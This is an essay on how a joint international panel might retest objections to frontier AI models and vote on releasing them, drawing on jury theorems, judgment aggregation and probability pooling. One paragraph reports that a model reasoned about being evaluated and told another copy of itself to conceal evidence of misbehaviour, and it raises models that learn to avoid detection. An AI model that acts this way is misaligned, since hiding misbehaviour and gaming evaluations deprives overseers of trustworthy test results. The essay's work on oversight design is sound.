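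George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to end advisory committee meetings on individual drugs because he found them redundant and a lot of work, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. One committee still met in 2026 to vote on two therapies, RAPS reported. Unlike Tidmarsh, FAS's *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* favours such meetings and recommends a vote whenever a committee reviews a product. It also recommends that members stop voting one after another, which lets early votes sway later ones. Governments could avoid unwelcome findings if a joint body's charter let them choose when to consult the evaluators.

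FDA staff also disagree with each other, though seldom with colleagues in their own discipline. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* counted 155 disagreements over new drugs from 2011 to 2015, of which 137 were between different disciplines or involved the agency's leaders. Twelve of the disagreements were about whether to approve a drug at all, and eleven of those drugs reached the market with a condition, such as a further study or a plan to manage the risks.

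If an AI panel's cybersecurity specialists are worried about a model and its biologists are not, the panel might reach a similar compromise by approving a limited release with monitoring. That would not help if the developer wanted to publish the weights.

### Technical judges at the Unified Patent Court

Some courts have appointed technical experts as judges. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and handles patent disputes for a group of EU states, has both legally and technically qualified judges. Its central division normally sits with two legal judges from different countries and one technical judge. The court picks the technical judge from a pool for their knowledge of the field. Local divisions have three legal judges and add a technical judge when a party asks or when they hear a challenge to the patent's validity. On appeal, the usual panel has three legal and two technical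 judges.

The technical judges have full votes. They can correct a colleague who has misunderstood the chemistry while the panel is still deliberating, which an outside expert cannot do. However, a lawyer always presides, and the presiding judge's vote decides a tie on a local panel of four.

The court can also order an experiment to settle a disputed fact, so judges and evaluators differ in degree. But its judges mostly weigh what the parties submit, and they apply existing law on patent validity. A mixed bench like this would suit disputes about whether an AI panel followed its charter, but would be less useful for finding out what a new model can do.

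### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a court that would consider only scientific facts. He first described it in 1967, and in 1976 a presidential task force that he chaired published a plan for a trial run. Advocates for each side of a controversy would list their factual claims. Their opponents would accept or challenge each one, and the two sides would cross-examine each other on the challenged claims. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, would then publish its view of the facts. It would not recommend a policy, because Kantrowitz wanted elected officials to do that.

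The federal trial never took place. Critics doubted that a panel could separate facts from values as cleanly as the plan required. Others thought that cross-examination would reward good debaters, or that an official verdict would make uncertain science look settled. In the late 1970s, Minnesota Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court for a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the line's opponents and the utilities could not agree on which questions it should hear, and the court never met.

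METR's three readings support the critics to some extent, because whether to count cheating as a failure depends on which danger one has in mind and is not only a technical detail. The Minnesota dispute may be the more useful warning for a joint body. A state that expects to lose on a narrow factual question will want a broader one, so the charter has to define the evaluators' questions before any model is in dispute.

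### Votes on shared edits to a model

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, November 2026) tested what happens when parties with different private evidence vote on changes to a shared model. O'Hare had in mind companies that apply the same published safety rule, such as a voltage limit for electronic parts in spacecraft. Each company holds confidential test records showing that the rule is wrong for some of its parts. O'Hare wrote such a rule into a small neural network and had three simulated parties vote on edits to it, each according to its own records.

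When an edit needed only two of three votes, two parties could pass one that left their own decisions unchanged but harmed the third. If two parties wanted opposite corrections, each could win in turn, so the model switched back and forth and ended up with whichever edit passed last.

Unanimity had other problems. The records contained some errors, and in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases a party that was wrong vetoed the correct fix. Unanimity also didn't reliably block bad edits. In one conflict, the only limit that all three parties would accept extended to an area where one of them had no records. That party saw no reason to object, and the edit broke as many decisions as it repaired. Vetoes also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that the other's private limit was about 37, when it was 38.

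O'Hare then tried a rule under which a veto stood only if an independent test house remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed the objection. This resolved the conflicts and required the parties to disclose only 1 to 13 records. But the simulation used the known truth as the test house's result, so the retest could never be wrong and, as O'Hare acknowledges, the rule was guaranteed to work.

The experiment shows that honest voters can produce these failures. An evaluator from State B could veto a safe model in good faith because of a faulty test, and replacing a partisan evaluator with an impartial one would not prevent that. But the experiment provides little evidence about how states behave. Its voters were programs that compared an edit with some records. They had no governments to please and nothing else to bargain over, and the share of wrong vetoes depended on how many errors O'Hare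 put into the records. O'Hare's company may also sell services based on the mechanism he recommends, which uses no votes.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports results more favorable to the veto. Where the parties' interests conflicted, they enacted a change in 15 of 24 cases under majority rule but in only two under unanimity, and both of those changes benefited everyone. In another set of games, the party asking for a change vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed it. A veto protects its holder well when the holder can tell what would harm it, as these parties could. Governments often can't tell whether a frontier model would harm them, so there is a good case for making them test an objection before it counts.

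### Retesting a disputed objection

A joint body could adapt O'Hare's rule to findings about a model. The procedure might run as follows.

1. The objecting evaluators describe the danger they found and hand over the test that revealed it.
2. Before anyone repeats the test, both sides agree in writing on how to score it and on what result would change their minds.
3. A team that took no part in the original evaluation, and that neither state controls, repeats the test and also looks for the same danger by a different method.
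4. The team reports within a fixed period, such as thirty days. A model awaiting release stays unreleased until then.
5. If the team confirms the danger, the objection stands. If it does not, the objection no longer blocks the model, but the panel publishes it with its reasons. If the result is unclear, or the two sides turn out to disagree only about acceptable risk, the panel votes.

The different method in the third step matters because repeating a flawed test tends to repeat its flaw. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) similarly found that when a language model answered a question by majority vote and then reasoned about it further, it usually confirmed the original answer. Human evaluators may change their minds more readily, but those who designed a test are poorly placed to see its flaws.

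Real retests make mistakes, unlike the one in O'Hare's simulation. A retest that gives the right answer 90% of the time would overturn about 29 of the 32 wrong vetoes, but it would also throw out one in ten correct objections. State B would therefore lose some protection against dangerous models, and it might reasonably ask for a second retest before losing an objection about a catastrophic risk.

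Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the behaviour won't appear in a hundred runs. A team needs 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and for some dangers even 1% would be far too high. One clear failure can therefore confirm an objection, but a clean retest refutes it only if the team has done enough runs.

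A clean result is also ambiguous if the model can detect tests. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A retest team would therefore need access to the model's answers, its internal reasoning and records of how the developer had used it.

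Finding a neutral team would be hard. O'Hare's mechanism relies on a set of test cases that no party chose, and he knows of no field that has one. There may also be no laboratory that both the US and Chinese governments would accept and that has enough computing power to test a frontier model. The two governments would probably have to build one or let mixed teams work under joint supervision.

Some objections will rest on secret evidence. If State B's evaluators found that a model can exploit a flaw in State B's power grid, they would not want to share the test with a team that might include State A's citizens. State A might also raise weak objections to learn what State B tests for, much as the parties O'Hare describes extracted private limits from votes. The panel could let a few cleared members see the evidence and limit how many retests each state may demand, but a state with a real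 secret might still prefer to lose the objection than share the evidence.

The procedure also helps much less with decisions about training runs, because there is no model to retest. A team could test the developer's earlier models and check its plans, but if the evaluators' forecasts still differ, the panel will have to decide despite the disagreement.

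## How many votes approval should need

If the evaluators still disagree after retesting, the panel has to count votes, and the drafters need a reason to choose one threshold over another. Mathematicians and economists have studied this problem for more than two centuries, mostly with juries in mind. Their main result is a formula for the number of votes required, based on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

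### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first such result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member of a group independently picks the correct one with probability p. If p is above one half, a simple majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When p is 0.6, a majority vote among nine people is right 73% of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time. When p is 0.8, nine people are enough to reach 98%. But if p is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member. Nine people who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

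The jury theorem needs a correct answer to exist, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls its main metaphysical assumption. Whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether that risk is acceptable may not. The theorem therefore applies to an AI panel only if the charter first defines what counts as too dangerous.

Members must also be right more often than not, and their errors must be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two premises are in tension. On an AI panel, for example, evaluators become competent by studying the same test results, which also leads them to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that a huge group is infallible but defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

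### Adding the costs of the two errors

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority minimises errors when approving and blocking are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. The proof also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Neither assumption seems right for frontier models, because most models that reach the panel will probably be safe enough, and approving a dangerous one could be far worse than delaying a safe one.

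Let q be the chance, before the evaluators test a model, that it is too dangerous. Let R be the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false block. Assume that each of n evaluators is right with probability p, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

A vote to approve is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and a vote to block is the reverse. At p = 0.8 this ratio is 4. One vote to approve cancels one vote to block, so only the difference between the two totals matters. If v evaluators approve and n − v block, the odds that the model is dangerous become

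q/(1 − q) × (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2v)

Approving costs R if the model is dangerous, and blocking costs 1 if it is safe. The panel should therefore approve when R times these odds is less than 1. Taking logarithms and solving for v gives the rule: approve when

v > n/2 + [ln R + ln(q/(1 − q))] / [2 ln(p/(1 − p))]

Approval should need a simple majority, plus extra votes when dangerous models are common or a false approval would do serious harm. Fewer extra votes are needed when evaluators are more accurate, because each vote is then stronger evidence.

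*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies the best rule for members who share a goal but differ in ability. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a general result that allows for errors of unequal severity and unequal prior probabilities. The formula above is a simple case of that result.

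When abilities differ, the best rule gives each member a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time should count as much as 2.6 evaluators who are right 70% of the time. Groups with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes three jurors who are right 70% of the time on average. Their majority is right 78% of the time if each juror is right 70% of the time, but always right if two jurors are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time.

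A new joint body would have no track records from which to calculate such weights. State B would also distrust any record used to give its own evaluators less say. Equal votes are a reasonable starting point, and the drafters could allow for revisiting them later.

### Six or seven votes out of nine

Suppose that one model in ten is too dangerous, so q is 0.1. The formula then gives these thresholds for the nine-member panel.

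| R (cost of a false approval relative to a false block) | Votes needed if evaluators are right 80% of the time | Votes needed if they are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 9 |

If the two errors are equally harmful, four votes are enough, because nine in ten models are safe. A simple majority (five of nine) is right for an R of about 10, and the usual two-thirds majority (six of nine) is right for an R of 100.

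The best threshold changes little with R. At 80% accuracy, R has to rise sixteenfold to add one vote. Six votes are best for any R between 36 and 576, and seven for any R between 576 and 9,216. The prior chance that a model is dangerous has a similarly small effect. If half of all models were dangerous instead of a tenth, the best threshold for an R of 100 would be seven votes instead of six. Negotiators who disagree widely about the risks may therefore favor thresholds that differ by only one vote.

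The next table shows what each rule would do at 80% accuracy. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors over 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, with each false block counted as 1.

| Votes needed | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked | Cost if R = 100 | Cost if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 213 | 1,976 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 108 | 384 |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% | 239 | 267 |
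| 9 | Almost none | 87% | 779 | 779 |

In both columns, requiring unanimity leads to greater losses than requiring six votes. Unanimity is better than a threshold of eight only if a false approval is more than 147,000 times as harmful as a false block. Someone might believe that about a model that could kill everyone, but they should probably then prefer banning such models to voting on each one.

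The thresholds depend on how well the evaluators spot danger. If they approve 80% of safe models but 30% of dangerous ones, as in the earlier examples, the best threshold rises to seven votes for an R of 100 and eight for an R of 1,000.

### When every evaluator makes the same mistake

These figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that all nine evaluators rely on one test, which misses the hazard in 5% of dangerous models, and that all nine vote to approve those models. No threshold can then bring the false approval rate below 5%. The rate is 6.9% with a threshold of five votes, 5.3% with six, and 5.0% with unanimity.

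With R at 1,000 and a threshold of seven, this shared failure causes about 95% of the expected loss, so the drafters would do far more good by adding a second test that works differently than by arguing over the threshold. If the second test also missed 5% of hazards, independently of the first, only 0.25% of hazards would get past both.

Evaluators might also share errors within their own groups. If each group of three always votes as one, and each group is right 80% of the time, the panel effectively has three opinions. Six votes then represent only two opinions, which is too few when R is 100. All three groups would have to agree, as the seven-vote rule for mixed panels requires. When R is 1,000, even a unanimous vote would be too little evidence, and the panel would do better to block every model.

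The best data on shared errors come from committees of AI models. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items with known answers, such as computer programs that did or did not contain a planted fault. Openly available models from different families scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that two models always err together. At that level, Li and Hai's formula implies that if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of infinitely many voters would still be wrong 14% of the time.

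Li and Hai also compared ways of setting the threshold. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the threshold according to the loss from each of the two errors, while wrongly assuming independence, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it only slightly more, to 50.77, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

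This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the simple formula, but the stakes in the experiment were low. Li and Hai weighted the two errors by how harmful each was and by how common dangerous and safe items were, and the ratio of the weights never went above 4 to 1. If one model in ten is dangerous, an R of 100 gives a ratio of about 11 to 1, and an R of 1,000 gives about 111 to 1. Shared failures matter more as that ratio rises. It is also unclear whether human evaluators share more or fewer errors than language models do.

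Shared failures can even make a unanimous vote less reassuring than a divided one. In the shared-test example, a model that all nine evaluators approve has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If eight approve and one objects, the chance is about 1 in 155,000, because the objection rules out the kind of test failure that fools everyone. The 4% figure is that high partly because only 13% of safe models get unanimous approval. If 80% did, the chance of danger after a unanimous vote would fall below 1%, but an eight-to-one vote would still be far more reassuring.

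*When consensus acquits* similarly argues that counting votes is not the best rule when someone may have bribed or threatened the panel, because an honest panel and a captured one look most alike when everyone agrees. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. An AI panel could hardly copy this rule, because evaluators who knew about it would arrange for one colleague to object. But the charter could require one more test, using a different method, whenever the panel unanimously approves a high-risk model.

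### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far each evaluator has voted according to their own results. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied jurors who also consider when their votes would change the verdict. They found that requiring a unanimous verdict can then lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people than a smaller one.

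The same reasoning applies to a panel that needs nine votes to approve a model. Suppose one evaluator's test suggests that the model is dangerous. Their vote changes the panel's decision only if the other eight approve. If those eight are voting honestly, their eight good results outweigh the one bad result, and the odds are about 147,000 to 1 that the model is safe. The evaluator should therefore approve it too, despite the bad result.

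The other eight can reason in the same way, so they cannot all be voting honestly. But if everyone always approved, the votes would carry no information, and each evaluator would do better to trust their own test. In the stable outcome, evaluators with good results always approve and those with bad results sometimes do.

At 80% accuracy, with q at 0.1 and R at 100, evaluators with bad results would approve 44% of the time. The unanimous panel would approve 0.5% of dangerous models and block 66% of safe ones. If approval needed only six votes, the panel would approve 0.3% of dangerous models and block 8.6% of safe ones, and no evaluator would gain by voting against their own evidence. Adding evaluators to the unanimous panel would not help, because as it grew without limit it would approve 0.6% of dangerous models and block 72% of safe ones.

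Majority rule with veto power is a possible remedy. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) cites a 2018 argument by Bouton and colleagues that this rule is better than unanimity when members sometimes have a private reason to oppose one of the options. Members can vote no without stopping the proposal, and can veto it when necessary. An evaluator with a mild doubt could then record it honestly. On a panel of rivals, however, a government could tell its evaluators to use the veto every time.

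### What happened in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory with groups of three and six people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each person saw a private clue that was right 70% of the time, and the group then voted on a choice that resembled conviction or acquittal. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The actual shares were 36% and 48%.

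The theory predicts that groups of six will convict the innocent more often than groups of three (19% of the time against 14%), but in the experiment they did so less often. This is largely because only 48% of the people in groups of six whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict, rather than the predicted 65%. Since a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction, that difference lowers the expected rate of false convictions in groups of six from 19% to about 7%. If evaluators of AI models also reason less strategically than the theory assumes, a unanimity rule would lead to fewer false approvals than the theory predicts, though it would still block most safe models.

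Evaluators would normally talk before voting, but people in these experiments could not always do so. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, much as the theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and groups made better decisions under every rule, whether their members had common or conflicting interests.

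Coughlan had already replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer on theoretical grounds in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). Real juries can end in a mistrial, and jurors can talk to each other. Coughlan found that adding either feature to the model creates general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence and unanimity produces fewer wrong verdicts than any other rule.

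The possibility of a mistrial changes what a lone objection does. If one vote to block only sends the model back for more tests, an evaluator with a bad result loses little by reporting it. But nine independent evaluators with 80% accuracy would all approve a safe model only 13% of the time, so most safe models would go back. Coughlan's result is a good argument for unanimity when another round of tests costs little, but it seems weaker when each week of delay loses the developer money.

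Discussion may also help less on an AI panel than in laboratory experiments. Evaluators can show each other their test logs, which are harder to fake than a juror's impression of a witness. But if State A's evaluators always want approval, their colleagues will learn to discount what they say, and State A's evaluators may withhold bad results that nobody else has found. Discussion also doesn't help with a hazard that every test missed.

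### Who would set the cost ratio

The formula needs a value for R, and no test can supply one. In criminal law, William Blackstone made a famous attempt to set one with his maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* reads the maxim as an instruction to give more weight to avoiding wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. It notes that requiring more votes to convict seems the natural way to do this, though strategic voting can defeat that purpose. AI policy has no maxim of comparable authority.

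The two states would probably disagree about R even if they feared the same disasters, because delay would hurt them unequally. Suppose each state would lose 1,000 units from a false approval. If the body blocks a safe model from a company in State A, State A loses 10 units in revenue and time, while State B loses only 1. R is then 100 for State A and 1,000 for State B. At 80% accuracy, State A would want six votes and State B seven. If the drafters added up both states' losses, R would be about 182, and six votes would be enough.

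An honest difference of this kind is small enough to negotiate. It is much harder to bargain with a state that gains from delay. If State B is trying to catch up, it may benefit from blocking State A's safe model, and no value of R describes that position. State B would prefer to block unless it thought the model so safe, and so useful to State B, that approval was better than the time gained. Either government could be the one blocking or the one blocked, depending on whose model was up for a vote, so both have some reason to accept one moderate threshold for all models.

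Differences in patience also affect how long the panel keeps testing. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, modelled a committee that gathers evidence until enough members vote for the same option. In this model, simple majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members than supermajority rules are, and rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

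On the nine-member panel, a simple majority rule would let State A's three evaluators end the testing of their own country's model if two international members also wanted to stop. With a threshold of seven, they would need two more votes. This is a reason to set the threshold slightly higher than the formula gives, since the formula treats the evidence as fixed when more testing could add to it. But the extra time is useful only if the evaluators run tests that might change someone's mind.

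R should also vary with the decision, since a false approval is likely to do more harm when the company publishes the weights. The charter could require five votes for a small trial with selected customers, six for a general release and seven for publishing the weights. At 80% accuracy and with q at 0.1, these thresholds would suit values of R up to 36, 576 and 9,216 respectively.

The governments may find it easier to negotiate these vote thresholds than to agree in public on how bad a disaster would be. If they negotiate thresholds, they should also tell the evaluators not to add a safety margin of their own. Suppose each evaluator votes to block whenever there is any real doubt, and so approves only half of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. An approval from such a cautious evaluator is strong evidence that a model is safe, so for an R of 100 the best threshold falls to three votes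 out of nine. Requiring six votes from the same evaluators would block about 75% of safe models.

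## Whether to vote on verdicts, findings or probabilities

The same evaluators, with the same views, can approve a model under one method and block it under another. The charter could have them vote directly on the verdict. It could have them vote on findings, such as whether the biological risk is acceptable, and derive the verdict from those. Or it could have each evaluator estimate the probability of severe harm and then combine the estimates.

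### Three conditions that pass and a verdict that fails

Suppose a charter allows a model's release only if its biological risk is acceptable, its cyber risk is acceptable and people can adequately control it. Three evaluators each think the model fails a different condition.

| | Biological risk acceptable? | Cyber risk acceptable? | Human control adequate? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
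| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition separately, every condition passes by two to one and the charter requires approval, but if it votes on the verdict, all three evaluators vote to block.

This is the discursive dilemma, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described as a problem for courts. In their example, two of three judges find that a contract was valid and two find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but only one judge finds both, so two of the three would find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the same thing can happen in any group that bases a decision on several linked judgments.

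This can happen on the nine-member panel too. If a different three evaluators reject each of the three conditions, every condition passes by six to three, although all nine evaluators would block the model. Requiring seven votes for each condition would prevent this, but it could still happen with a longer list of conditions. With nine conditions, each could pass by eight to one even if each evaluator rejected a different one.

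### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that any voting rule with three features will sometimes leave the group with judgments that are incomplete, contradict each other or omit something that the others imply. The first feature is that the rule accepts any combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are consistent (universal domain). The second is that the result does not depend on who holds which opinion (anonymity). The third is that the same pattern of support produces the same group answer on every question (systematicity). The proof needs only two members, who judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

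A two-thirds rule has all three features, but it fails in the example above, where each condition gets two of the three votes and blocking gets all three. The drafters therefore have to give something up.

They could give up universal domain and hope that the evaluators disagree in an orderly way. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other, majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members. A panel fits this pattern if State A's evaluators accept every condition and State B's reject every one. The dilemma is more likely on an honest panel of specialists who each worry about their own field. Similarly, disagreements among reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration were mostly between disciplines.

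Giving up anonymity, the requirement that all members' votes count equally, would mean letting one person settle contradictions, which rival states would probably resist. The panel could instead require unanimity for every finding, but then it would leave many questions unanswered. The drafters will probably have to choose between voting on the conditions and voting on the verdict.

### The case for voting on conditions

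Voting on conditions makes better use of what the evaluators know. Suppose nine evaluators each judge whether a model meets three conditions. They are right about each condition 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Suppose also that a dangerous model fails exactly one condition. In a verdict vote, an evaluator approves a model only if they think it meets all three.

| What the panel votes on | Votes needed | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
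|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 5 | 53% | 0.3% |
| The verdict | 3 | 92% | 10% |
| Each condition | 5 | 94% | 2% |
| Each condition | 6 | 76% | 0.3% |

Requiring six votes on each condition stops as many dangerous models as requiring five votes on the verdict, but lets many more safe ones through. An evaluator who wrongly rejects one condition still helps to judge the other two, whereas in a verdict vote the model loses that evaluator's vote because of the one mistake.

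With five votes needed either way, the two methods disagree about 41% of the safe models in this example. At a given threshold, voting on conditions can only make approval easier. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out, a conclusion that wins a majority also wins when the group votes on the premises, because everyone who accepts the conclusion accepts each premise. Real panels may disagree less often, since an evaluator who is relaxed about one risk may be relaxed about the others. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the problem matters much in practice.

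Voting on each condition also gives the body reasons it can publish. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that a vote on the conclusion leaves the group's view of the premises unspecified, so a developer would learn that its model had failed but not what to fix. The body could instead publish each evaluator's reasons, but in the three-evaluator example most of the panel rejected each of the three objections. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that leaving the premises unspecified is perhaps acceptable in law but not in general. It would be awkward for a joint body that had to treat the next model consistently.

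### The case for voting on the verdict

Condition votes are easier to manipulate than verdict votes. Evaluator 1 objects only to the biological risk, and the model passes. If Evaluator 1 also votes against the cyber condition, that condition fails by two to one and the model stays blocked, as Evaluator 1 wanted. The panel then publishes a false finding about cyber risk. In a verdict vote, an evaluator who wants the model blocked can vote to block it without misreporting a finding.

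The wording of the list also matters. If the charter merged biological and cyber risk into one condition on misuse, Evaluators 1 and 2 would both find that condition unmet, and the model would fail even though no evaluator had changed their mind. A state that wanted more approvals would therefore ask for many narrow conditions, and a more cautious state would ask for a few broad ones. List and Pettit observe that there is no independent basis for treating some propositions as premises and others as conclusions, so the states could argue indefinitely about which conditions to list.

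A series of narrow majorities can also hide a lot of doubt. If each of three conditions is as likely as not to hold before the vote, and each evaluator is right 80% of the time, a two-to-one vote that a condition holds makes it 80% likely. The chance that all three hold is then only 51%, which few people would accept for a dangerous technology.

Voting on each condition seems better for a panel that has to explain its decisions, if the charter fixes the list of conditions before any model is in dispute and requires more than a simple majority on each one. Also requiring a majority for the verdict would cancel the advantage, because the panel could approve no more than 53% of the safe models in the example above. Asking members for probabilities deals more directly with doubt that accumulates across conditions.

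### Five low estimates and four high ones

Suppose approval requires a chance of severe harm below 1%. Five evaluators put the chance at 0.5% and four put it at 10%.

| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on whether the chance is below 1% | Five of nine say yes | Approve |
| Median | 0.5% | Approve |
| Mean | 4.7% | Block |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 2% | Block |

The last method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root and converts the result back into a probability.

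The majority and the median always give the same result when the number of evaluators is odd. Neither depends on how far an estimate lies from the limit, so the result would be the same whether the four worried evaluators had said 2% or 90%. This protects the panel from exaggeration, but it also discards a serious warning from four of its nine members.

The mean suits a panel that thinks one of the nine estimates is right but has no idea which. High estimates affect the mean far more than low ones. If eight evaluators say 0.1% and the ninth says 9%, the mean is 1.1% and the model stays blocked, so each evaluator has close to a veto. The others can do little to offset a high estimate. Even if the five who said 0.5% had said zero, the mean would have fallen only from 4.7% to 4.4%.

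The geometric mean of odds treats doubling the odds and halving them as equal and opposite changes, so one member can move the result up or down by exaggerating. If one of the five had said one in a million instead of 0.5%, the pooled figure would have fallen to 0.8% and the model would have passed. A single estimate of zero would make the result zero, whatever anyone else said.

One protection is to drop the three highest and three lowest estimates and average the rest, which gives 3.7% here. A national group of three could then no longer move the result outside the range of the other six estimates.

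### What the evaluators know in common

Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that averaging probabilities may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to get closer to the truth. Geometric pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of the odds, and multiplicative pooling, which combines the strength of each person's evidence, can both be justified as ways to get closer to the truth. According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when everyone shares the same evidence and multiplicative pooling when people hold separate evidence.

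When evaluators have seen different evidence, their combined estimate depends heavily on the probability they started from. If all nine began at a 1% chance of severe harm, their final estimates imply that four found evidence that raised the odds elevenfold and five found evidence that halved them. Applying all nine changes to the starting odds gives an 82% chance of severe harm. If they all began at 5%, the same final estimates imply a chance of about one in 120,000.

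AI evaluators would probably run many of the same tests, so geometric pooling suits them better. But a national evaluator might also have seen secret results, and no formula can isolate how much those results affected its estimate. Sharing the evidence, where governments allow it, would be safer than choosing a formula to compensate for missing evidence.

Averaging causes another difficulty when the panel orders more tests, because averaging and then updating on the new evidence can give a different answer from updating first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this among the objections to averaging. Suppose a retest comes back clean, and a clean result is five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the panel updates its average of 4.7%, it gets 0.98% and approves. If each evaluator updates and the panel then averages, it gets 1.02% and blocks.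 Geometric pooling gives 0.4% in either order, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls methods unaffected by the order "externally Bayesian".

Using probabilities can also reduce the discursive dilemma. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes pooling the probabilities of basic events first, then using the results to constrain the probabilities of other events. Suppose each of the three evaluators in the earlier example sees a 10% chance of harm from the hazard they worry about and a 0.4% chance from each of the other two. Averaging hazard by hazard gives 3.6% for each, or about 10% for at least one if the hazards are independent. Averaging the evaluators' overall estimates gives about 11%. The body would block the model under either method, because one evaluator's high estimate for a hazard still raises the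 average when the other two disagree.

These methods work only if the evaluators are estimating the same thing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe AI harms would be over five years. On its scale, "severe" financial losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category. A charter would have to specify whether such a loss counts.

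The evaluators should also make their estimates separately, before they hear each other's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts individually write down their estimates and reasons, discuss them, and then revise, with no requirement to agree. The panel could compare each evaluator's first and revised estimates to see how much they changed after the discussion.

### Cooke's weights

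All these methods give the evaluators equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the Classical Model, that weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. The analysts who run it know the true answers or will learn them later. One question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella (the answer was 200). Experts usually give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

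An expert scores well for accuracy if the true answers fall inside and outside the stated ranges about as often as the expert's stated probabilities imply. Narrower ranges score higher for information. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to experts below an accuracy cutoff, and takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

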